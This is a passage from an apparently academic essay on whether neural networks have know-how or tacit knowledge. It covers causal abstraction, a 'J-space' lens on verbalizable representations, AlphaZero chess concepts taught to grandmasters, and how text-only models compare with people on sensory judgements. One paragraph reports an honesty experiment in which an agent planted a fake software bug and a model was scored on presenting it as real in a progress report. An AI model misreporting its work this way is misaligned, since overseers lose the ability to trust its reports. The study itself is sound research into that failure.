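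A function vector is compact because it selects a procedure that the rest of the network can already carry out, rather than containing the procedure itself. Similarly, the word "backwards" is enough to make someone recite the alphabet in reverse without explaining how. A function vector is also a better candidate than a character count for content that is neither true nor false, because an instruction such as "give the opposite" can be suitable or unsuitable but not true or false. That puts it close to an intention, which Chalmers treats as an attitude to an action, though a vector that a researcher has added from outside is hardly the model's own intention.

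### Whether any algorithm would fit

All of these studies match a network's states to the steps of an algorithm, and a researcher with enough freedom in choosing the match could find whatever algorithm they were looking for. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

Causal abstraction is a formal version of the intervention test. A researcher chooses a map that translates the network's activations into the variables of an algorithm. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if changing the activations has the same effect, after translation, as changing the corresponding variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network counts as implementing any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

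For example, suppose a network's activations are different for every pair of numbers it receives. A sufficiently powerful map could identify the pair from the activations and work out whether to carry the 1. The network would then appear to have a variable for carrying, even though only the map implements the algorithm. Nonlinear probes raise the same problem on a smaller scale, which is why Hewitt and Liang tested them on random labels.

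The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can do little computing of their own. Most studies already do this, on the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in their activations. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and that without this restriction there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in order to improve the fit. They argue that any claim that a network implements an algorithm depends on an assumption about how networks encode information, and that researchers should study that assumption directly.

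Requiring a linear map also leaves researchers free to choose which variables it must recover. When numbers are arranged on a circle, a linear map can easily recover the cosines and sines of their angles, but it cannot recover the numbers as ordinary quantities because they do not lie along one line. Whether the clock algorithm passes the test therefore depends on whether its variables are the numbers themselves or their coordinates on the circle.

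The strongest results in this area rest on more than a well-fitting map between a network's states and an algorithm's variables. Nanda's team replaced most of one layer with formulas, and the network kept adding correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that a helix through the numbers in random order has no effect. The pizza account predicted which pairs a weakened network would get wrong, which a map that can fit any algorithm does not do. The objection is more serious for claims that rest only on a good match between states and variables, without a control or a prediction about errors.

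### Which of these procedures are know-how

There is no agreed standard for know-how in a machine, so whether a model has it depends on which conditions one accepts. Three conditions are reasonable in light of the philosophical debate. The system should succeed on new cases. A shared mechanism should be responsible for that success, as Davies requires of tacit knowledge. The system should also be able to use the ability in different tasks, including tasks where it has to hold back the immediate result. Without this last condition, many simple devices would count as having know-how.

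The networks that do modular addition meet the first two conditions about as well as any system could. But they are regular mechanisms that do only one thing whenever they receive two numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) rightly calls the method of Nanda's network a clever algorithm, but a clock also adds hours by turning through angles, and nobody thinks it knows how to add.

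Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the strongest candidate for know-how. The same feature contributes to sums, tables and journal references, and the model can use a result in a further step instead of writing it down. Combining remembered sums with estimates does not disqualify the method, because people who are good at mental arithmetic do the same. The case for GPT-J is less convincing. The helix also plays a part in subtraction and several other operations, but in three of the five other tasks that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried, it captured less of what the model used than a generic summary of the activations did.

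Line breaking is harder to classify. It works across many kinds of text and takes account of the word the model is about to write, but on current evidence it serves only one decision, whether to start a new line. It is closer to a perceptual ability, like seeing that a line is nearly full, than to knowing how to do something. A function vector is not a skill, but it suggests that a model has a state that represents a whole task, which is part of what Pavese's version of intellectualism requires.

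Philosophers who hold that know-how requires intention can reject all of these cases, since none of the experiments tested for it.

The successes also come from a search that favours procedures people can describe. Nikankin and colleagues began with rules they could recognise by eye, and the 9% of important units that fitted none of these rules showed no clear pattern. Zhong and colleagues set aside the networks without circles, and Lindsey's team had no satisfying explanation for most of their prompts. If models have know-how that no observer could put into words, it would be among these remaining cases, where it would look the same as a procedure nobody has worked out yet.

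## Whether the knowledge can be put into words

Three questions help distinguish knowledge that cannot be described from knowledge that nobody has described yet: can the model report what it has learned, can a researcher describe it, and can a person learn it from the model?

Neuweg distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "tacit". A model's knowledge is tacit in the weak sense if the model cannot report it but a researcher can describe it, and in the strong sense if nobody could ever describe it. Malik notes that intellectualists can accept tacit knowledge in the weak sense, since it allows all know-how to be translated into knowledge of facts. Only knowledge that is tacit in the strong sense would count against their view.

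Whether a person can learn the knowledge is a separate question. A correct description of a skill may not be enough to teach it, and a person might learn a skill from a model even if nobody has managed to describe it.

### What a model is poised to say

Language models can often state what they inferred in training, but Claude incorrectly described how it had added 36 and 59. Models can evidently report only some of what they compute. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for an internal difference between the computations a model can report and those it can't.

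Their technique is called the Jacobian lens, after the matrix that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. At each token, the model keeps a list of activations that every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W turns this list into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues took the activations h at an earlier layer and calculated how a small change there would alter the final activations, both at the same position t and at every later position t′. They then averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

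J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

To read a particular activation, they multiply it by J and let the model's own last step turn the result into probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that an activation like this one tends to make the model produce, now or later.

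The averaging separates what the model could output from what it is about to output. Suppose a change in the activations makes "Paris" more likely in a prompt that asks for the capital of France. In other prompts, the same change might favour "French" or "euro". Averaging over many prompts reduces these prompt-specific effects and keeps the general tendency to mention France. An older technique, the logit lens, skips J and applies W directly to the earlier activations. It works well in late layers but often produces gibberish in early ones, where the model represents things differently.

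For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The word is neither in the prompt nor in the model's answer, "8".

### The size of the J-space

The lens assigns one direction in activation space to each token in the vocabulary. Since there are more tokens than dimensions, these directions could reconstruct almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the activations that are weighted sums of only a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The same units also carry everything else, so the J-space is not a separate part of the network.

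In the middle layers, only about 25 directions in the J-space are typically active above chance, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. The readouts make little sense in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly show the next token.

Twenty-five active directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, the lens showed nearly the whole list after the first few, including animals the model had not yet reached. The model was apparently representing the category, which the lens can only show as many animal names.

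### Whether the model relies on it

The lens selects activations by their effect on words, so some link with the model's reports is guaranteed. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer, and when they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

A stricter test split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which made up only 6–7% of its variation, and the remainder. Replacing the J-space part with another concept's put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was replaced at equal strength.

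The effect on reasoning is more surprising because the way the lens is built does not guarantee it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps gave the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A single swap of France for China also changed the capital, the language and the continent in answers to separate questions, much as one would expect from Davies's requirement of a shared mechanism. But swaps of this kind worked in only 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. They worked best for countries and worst for number words.

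The swaps did not affect some tasks. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in fluent Spanish.

The researchers also returned to the character count Claude uses to decide when to break a line. While the model was only continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". With the replacement, it answered "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F" without the replacement and "S" with it.

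So the model itself can state the count when asked, although it does not do so while using the count to break lines. But the count is only a result, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model could also describe how it compares the count with the line width. Similarly, for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order in Claude Opus 4.5, but did not show how the model had added 4 and 17.

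### What is lost and what survives

To suppress the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each position, across a band of layers. They spared any word among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, so that they would not just be deleting its answer. The strongest version, which covered the widest band, gave these results:

| Little or no effect | Well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
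|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | Trivia questions without options |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Two-step reasoning, which fell almost to zero |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Translation and summaries |
| Classifying the sentiment of a text | Analogies, sonnets and decoding a cipher |

The model could still do school mathematics fairly well if it wrote out the steps, but not if it had to answer immediately. Presumably, when it writes out the steps, it does not have to hold the intermediate results internally.

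Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. The results support this for multiple-choice questions, but much less when the model has to produce the fact itself, as the trivia scores show.

Even the limited version shows that information outside the verbalizable part of the network can be propositional. The answer to a multiple-choice question about chemistry is a true proposition, and the model can still pick it out when the J-space is suppressed. The model also uses propositions such as "this line has 46 characters" and "this passage is in Spanish" without going through the J-space. The boundary of the J-space separates two ways of using information, and the same content can be on either side.

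The grammatical judgements are closer to a speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar, because the model could still judge sentences after losing most of its verbalizable content. The experiment did not test whether the model could still state the rule.

Knowledge in the J-space is not necessarily propositional either. The lens gives a list of words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" is not the proposition that spiders have eight legs. Chalmers raised the same objection about finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the lens treats the J-space as a bag of concepts and misses any structure relating them. The lens also handles only concepts with one-token names, and some of its readouts are uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues also cannot predict which new tasks will need the J-space.

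Models often state concepts they cannot apply, but in one of their experiments, teaching a model to state principles also changed how it behaved. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect, but did not train its behavior during the work. They then placed it in transcripts where an agent had planted a fake software bug, and asked for a progress report. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words connected with ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test of honesty, a similar removal undid only part of the improvement.

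Suppressing the J-space also made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, but it had the same effect when the model described someone opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The result is therefore evidence about how the model writes about experience in general, not evidence that it is acquainted with anything in Russell's sense.

### A comparison with conscious access

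Gurnee and colleagues took their idea from global workspace theory. According to this theory, most processing in the brain is unconscious, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared "workspace" that many specialised processes can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. They see clear evidence that information in the J-space is available for flexible use, and early signs that the model monitors itself.

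In people, a stimulus enters awareness abruptly once it passes a threshold. Dehaene and Naccache objected in their first draft that nobody had shown this for the J-space. The Anthropic team then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still think it unclear whether the limits on the J-space resemble human ones. They also point to other differences, including the model's lack of a body and of lasting memory for events.

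In another test, the model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country it implied or, to test deliberate avoidance, a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. In those layers, the verbalizable representation seems to matter more for holding an answer back than for giving it. Holding back an immediate response is part of what distinguishes know-how from a reflex, so this is modest evidence that the J-space contributes to know-how.

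The commentary came from several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, and Dehaene used a Claude model to help with the first draft, so it is not an independent check of the data.

Anthropic has released code for the method. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face community site, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. When the model was given "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34. The logit lens showed the word only in later layers. The article reproduces the readout on one example but does not repeat the swaps, on which the claims about reasoning depend.

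### Chess concepts taught by example

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. It produces no language, so it can't describe what it learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its activations for chess concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

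They represented a concept as a direction v in the activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so for each position they compared the line it preferred with a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for the simplest direction along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

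Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the better and worse lines. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and keeping it small sets most entries to zero. For plans that avoid something, the inequality reverses.

This produces many directions, most of them useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

- **Late learning.** They searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Concepts found there probably arose late in training.
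- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each direction from activations on AlphaZero's games and from activations on human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

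The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
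| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues showed the grandmasters examples of each concept but never told them what it was. They did this partly to avoid the risk of a bad explanation, and partly because any description in existing words makes a new idea sound like an old one. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to g5, which provokes a pawn move, and then retreats it to e3, where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight later on. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, White quietly moves the queen to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice. Each plan is easy enough to explain, and one grandmaster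 explained the second very well. It is much harder to say what the two plans have in common, and the researchers admit that their own attempt may not capture it.

These players may have learned to apply a concept without being given a maxim, the reverse of Ryle's chess pupil. If so, a person can acquire knowledge from a network even though it has not been put into words, either in the network's output or by the researchers. The concept may still be possible to state, since chess teachers often find words for a pattern long after players start using it. The lessons also consisted of particular truths, such as that Bg5 is the best move in a given position, and lacked only the general idea.

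The evidence for even this is thin. Schut and colleagues tested only four grandmasters and call the study a proof of concept. Some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves, which would help with many AlphaZero puzzles whatever the concept. The researchers also trained the student network on random positions to rule out this explanation, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

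### Sex from retinal photographs

Eye doctors examine photographs of the retina for signs of disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites evidence that they can't tell a patient's sex from such a photograph better than chance. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could, with an AUC of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5.

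Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes two later networks that also succeeded, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.80. The first network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source. That network seemed to rely on the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and the second on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. By 2025, *AI-Assisted identification* treated the ability as established and used it to look for differences in how diabetes damages the eyes of men and women.

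Other researchers looked for signs that a person could see. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school* lists several from earlier work on young adults. In women, the optic disc was more oval, the retina reflected more green and blue, and one of the arteries ran closer to the fovea. A simple statistical formula using only such measurements reached an AUC of 0.779. In 2023, Delavari and colleagues trained people to use visible signs.

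At least part of what distinguishes the photographs can therefore be put into words. The formula does worse than the best networks, which might mean that the networks also use signs nobody has named. But the scores come from different groups of patients and very different amounts of data, so the gap does not measure how much remains unstated. The networks also do not have to use the same signs that work for people. The formula describes the eyes, and showing that it also describes a network would take an intervention.

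### Race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. On chest X-rays the networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from other hospitals. Radiologists generally believe that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race.

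The researchers then tried to find the cue. They tested whether each candidate could predict race without the image:

| Candidate | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age, for mammograms | 0.61 |
| Diagnosed diseases | At most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | At most 0.65 |

They also altered the images. Clipping the brightest areas, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95. In most cases one ninth of an image was nearly as good as the whole. Networks kept working on images filtered to leave only the finest detail, which radiologists could no longer recognize as X-rays. Heavy blurring reduced performance. The AUC also fell to 0.75 when the training data had an equal distribution of diseases, so disease may play some part. But Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature that explained the result.

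These tests work best if there is one cue to find. Suppose a network can use any of ten weak cues spread across the image. Removing one would hardly matter because nine remain, and no single cue would predict race well. The tests would miss the cues even though someone could describe each one in a sentence. Gichoya and colleagues allow that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reached a different result with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well, but they predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions did poorly on data from another institution. The evidence suggested that they were inferring race from other characteristics that differed between the groups of patients. That explanation can be put into words, but it can't be assumed to hold for X-rays,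 where predictions did work across hospitals and the listed characteristics predicted race badly.

### Statements, skills and neither

The cases fall into different groups depending on who, if anyone, can state or use the knowledge.

| Case | Model can report it | Researchers can describe it | People have learned it from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in a line | Yes, if asked | Yes | Not tested |
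| Claude's method of addition | No, in the one case examined | Largely | Not tested |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Produces no language | Only loosely | Probably, in part |
| Sex from the retina | Produces no language | In part | Training uses signs that people can name |
| Race from X-rays | Produces no language | Not in Gichoya's study | No cue to teach |

The model produced a statement of the character count. Researchers put the method of addition and some of the retinal signs into words, so these are tacit in the weak sense at most. Of the cases here, only the chess concepts seem to have become a human skill without being adequately put into words. No one has put the cue for race into words or learned to use it.

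Whether the race case supports the strong reading depends on what counts as a statement. A network's weights are a complete written description of what it does, as the 420 parameters of the random network were, so in one sense everything it has learned can be stated. But nobody could read an X-ray by working through millions of weights. Neuweg's definition of tacit knowledge also covers what people cannot "adequately" explain, and by that looser standard the cue for race is tacit for now, though it would no longer be if someone found a short list of features that a radiologist could look for.

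## How models without bodies compare with people

Most people learn what orange looks like by seeing orange things, and what a hammer is for partly by holding one. A model trained only on text can learn about them only from what people have written. Comparing its judgements with people's gives some idea of how much of this knowledge language can supply. People blind from birth are a useful second comparison because they also depend on others for what they know about colours but, unlike the model, can touch, hear and move.

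### Comparing patterns of similarity

Nobody can put a person's idea of red next to a model's and check whether they match. Researchers can, however, compare how each relates red to other colours. They ask people how similar the colours in each pair are, get the same judgements from a model, and calculate how closely the two sets agree. These ratings, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical, are invented:

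| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Red and blue | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Orange and blue | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A common measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Here pᵢ and mᵢ are people's and the model's ratings of pair i, and p̄ and m̄ are their averages, about 0.37 and 0.40. The numerator is 0.21 and the denominator is 0.227, so r is 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some studies instead use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. People and the model both rate red and orange as most similar and orange and blue as least similar, so their rank correlation is 1, even though the model rates red and blue as twice as similar as people do.

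With only three pairs of colours, a model's similarity ranking could easily match people's by chance. Eighteen colours give 153 pairs, which makes a chance match much less likely. Researchers can get the model's ranking by asking it to rate each pair or by measuring how similar its activations are for the two colour words. Both methods test relations between colours, so even a perfect match would not show that a model is acquainted with red in Russell's sense.

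### Colours and sounds learned from text

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared human colour perception with activations for colour names in three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They took the names that people had given to 330 colour samples and placed each of the 18 most common names at the average position of its samples in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. For the models, they put each name into the same simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged each model's activations for that name.

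The best layer of BERT had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the colour space. The correlation was weak but above chance, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours' positions. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Colour names that tend to occur with the same few words matched worse.

The result of a second test looked much stronger. Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map to predict a sample's position in the colour space from the activations for its names. For BERT, the map accounted for up to 76 percentage points more of the variation than one trained on randomly reassigned positions. But most test samples had the same names as training samples, so the map could learn where each name belongs even if the model did not arrange the names like colours at all. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for latitude and longitude had a similar problem with places in the same country.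 Simple counts of which words occur near each other scored 70 to 72 points on the second colour test, so the low rank correlation is probably the better guide to what the models had learned.

Later models did far better when researchers asked them directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate each pair of stimuli ten times. They compared the average ratings with data from people who had seen, heard or tasted the stimuli.

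| Domain | Stimuli | Best correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recorded consonants | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

The match was weakest for timbre, the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a clarinet playing the same note. The score for consonants is better than it looks, because people don't agree much about consonants either. When Marjieh and colleagues split their participants into two halves, the halves' ratings correlated at 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch. They had no such correlation for taste or timbre, so the low scores there could be due to either the models or disagreement between people.

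Receiving colours as codes may also have helped the models. A code such as #FF0000 specifies the amounts of red, green and blue light, so the models could judge similarity partly by comparing numbers. The taste of quinine and the sound of a cello have no comparable code.

The pitch result is harder to explain as a comparison of numbers. Tones generally sound less alike the further apart they are, but Western listeners hear notes an octave apart as especially similar. The models' similarity ratings also rose sharply at exactly twelve semitones, which is one octave. The researchers had collected the pitch data recently, so the models cannot have memorised it. But the models could have learned from text that notes an octave apart sound alike, which is elementary music theory. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, the output mentioned octaves and frequency ratios.

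The models' use of colour words also depended on the language of the question. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 made this distinction when asked in Russian to name 330 colours, even though the colour codes were the same as in the English version. It mostly chose *siniy* for 18 of them and *goluboy* for 33, while Russian speakers did so for 29 and 26. In English, it chose "turquoise" for 46 colours, while people chose it for 15.

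GPT-4's correlation was higher than the average for the two older models by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and images might be expected to help most with colour. Because it improved about as much on pitch and taste, which images can hardly teach, Marjieh and colleagues attributed the improvement to richer training on text.

### What blind people know about appearance

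Blind people's knowledge of how things look helps test what language can convey to a person. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put them in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles, using a score that is higher when people use few words and agree on them.

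| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The groups agreed least about colour, the feature that is easiest to describe. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are gray", we would expect the groups to agree most about colour. Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not what colour it is, because birds come in many colours.

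The participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Both groups ranked elephants as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

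Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that the statistics of language could supply much of this knowledge without explicit inference. They used a simple model trained to predict which words occur near a given word, and measured how close each animal's name was to words for shapes, textures and colours. These measurements correlated with the judgements of both blind and sighted people. The model encoded shape much better than colour. It also encoded which animals are biologically related, so blind people could have learned those relationships from language too.

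In their *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge, but disagreed that tracking which words occur together explains how people learn from it. For every feature, blind and sighted people had more in common with each other than either had with the model. The model also made mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. For verbs like "twinkle" and "sparkle", blind and sighted people's judgements correlated at 0.90, while the statistics Lewis and colleagues used correlated at only 0.63 with blind people's judgements and 0.59 with sighted people's. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) went further on colour, arguing that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

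The model in this dispute was far simpler than a current language model, which can combine the facts that an ostrich is a bird and that birds have feathers. Its mistakes with goldfish therefore show little about what newer models can do. People also learn from much less language than language models do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 20,000 years to read, according to *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

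People can understand colour without knowing the colours of particular animals. Blind adults know that red and orange are similar to each other and unlike blue and green. The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* describes a later experiment about unfamiliar objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand. Blind and sighted participants gave the same answers when asked how likely another object of the same kind was to have the same colour. Because the objects were unfamiliar, participants cannot have learned the answers as separate facts about each one.

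But blind people, unlike text-only models, can touch and handle things. John Locke suggested that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, because he has felt shapes but never seen colours. Kim and colleagues admit that their results cannot rule this out as the reason blind people know more about shape than about colour. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* gives some evidence that people's own sensory and motor experience matters. When participants had to convey words by silent gestures, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that cannot be handled, but equally often for objects that can. For "banana", people in both groups might start by miming how to peel one. What blind people know therefore cannot show that language alone would be enough.

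### Ratings of sensation and movement

The comparison by Xu and colleagues covers much more than appearance. They used two published collections of ratings, by more than 4,300 people in total, and analysed about 4,400 words on 18 scales:

- Seven scales have no explicit connection with sensing or moving. They include how pleasant a word is, how exciting, and how easy it is to imagine what it refers to.
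- Six are sensory. People rated how much they experience something by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.
- Five are about movement. People rated how much they experience something through actions of the hand and arm, foot and leg, mouth and throat, torso, and the rest of the head.

The word "flower", for example, might get a high rating for smell and a low one for torso actions. Xu and colleagues had four models rate the same words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from text and images.

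People differ in their ratings, so no model could agree perfectly with all of them. The researchers therefore used the agreement between pairs of people as a benchmark, and counted the scales on which a model's agreement with individual people was not detectably lower.

| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
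| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 had any sensory or motor successes. On average, its ratings for touch, sight and actions of the hand and arm agreed with a person's more closely than another person's did. This benchmark is lenient, though, because a model trained on text by millions of people may give something close to an average opinion, and an average usually correlates better with individuals than they do with each other.

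Xu and colleagues also compared whole patterns of ratings. Pasta and roses may both get high ratings for smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are included. The two OpenAI models' patterns agreed with people's only slightly less on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but much less on the motor scales. The two Google models did about equally badly on the sensory and motor scales. These results held when the researchers controlled for how concrete or abstract the words were. DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

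They offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may write about movements less often than about sights and sounds, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations. If the first is correct, more text about movement would improve the results.

To estimate the effect of training on images, Xu and colleagues looked at where GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. If images were responsible, the gains should be largest on the scales most closely connected with vision. They measured this connection by correlating people's ratings on each scale with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily people can imagine something and 0.01 for taste. The strength of this correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM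 2. The gains extended to touch, presumably because how something looks is a clue to how it feels.

The pattern is what one would expect if images helped, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Marjieh and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and found no special gain for colour. A firmer answer would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

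### Agreement without experience

All these results are hard to interpret, mainly because people describe their sensations in the text that models train on. Someone who has never smelt a durian can know that it stinks because other people say so. A model could similarly learn from people's descriptions that roses have a strong scent and that thunder is loud. Its agreement with people would then show that it had learned their reports, but not that it had any other access to what they describe.

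In Xu's study, people were asked to rate how much they themselves experienced something through a sense or an action. When the researchers gave the models the same instructions, the models answered that they had no biological body and could not experience anything, so the researchers reworded the question to refer to what "human beings" experience. The people were therefore describing their own experience, while the models were predicting what people would say about theirs. Xu and colleagues still consider the models' answers valid as a reflection of people's collective ideas about the words.

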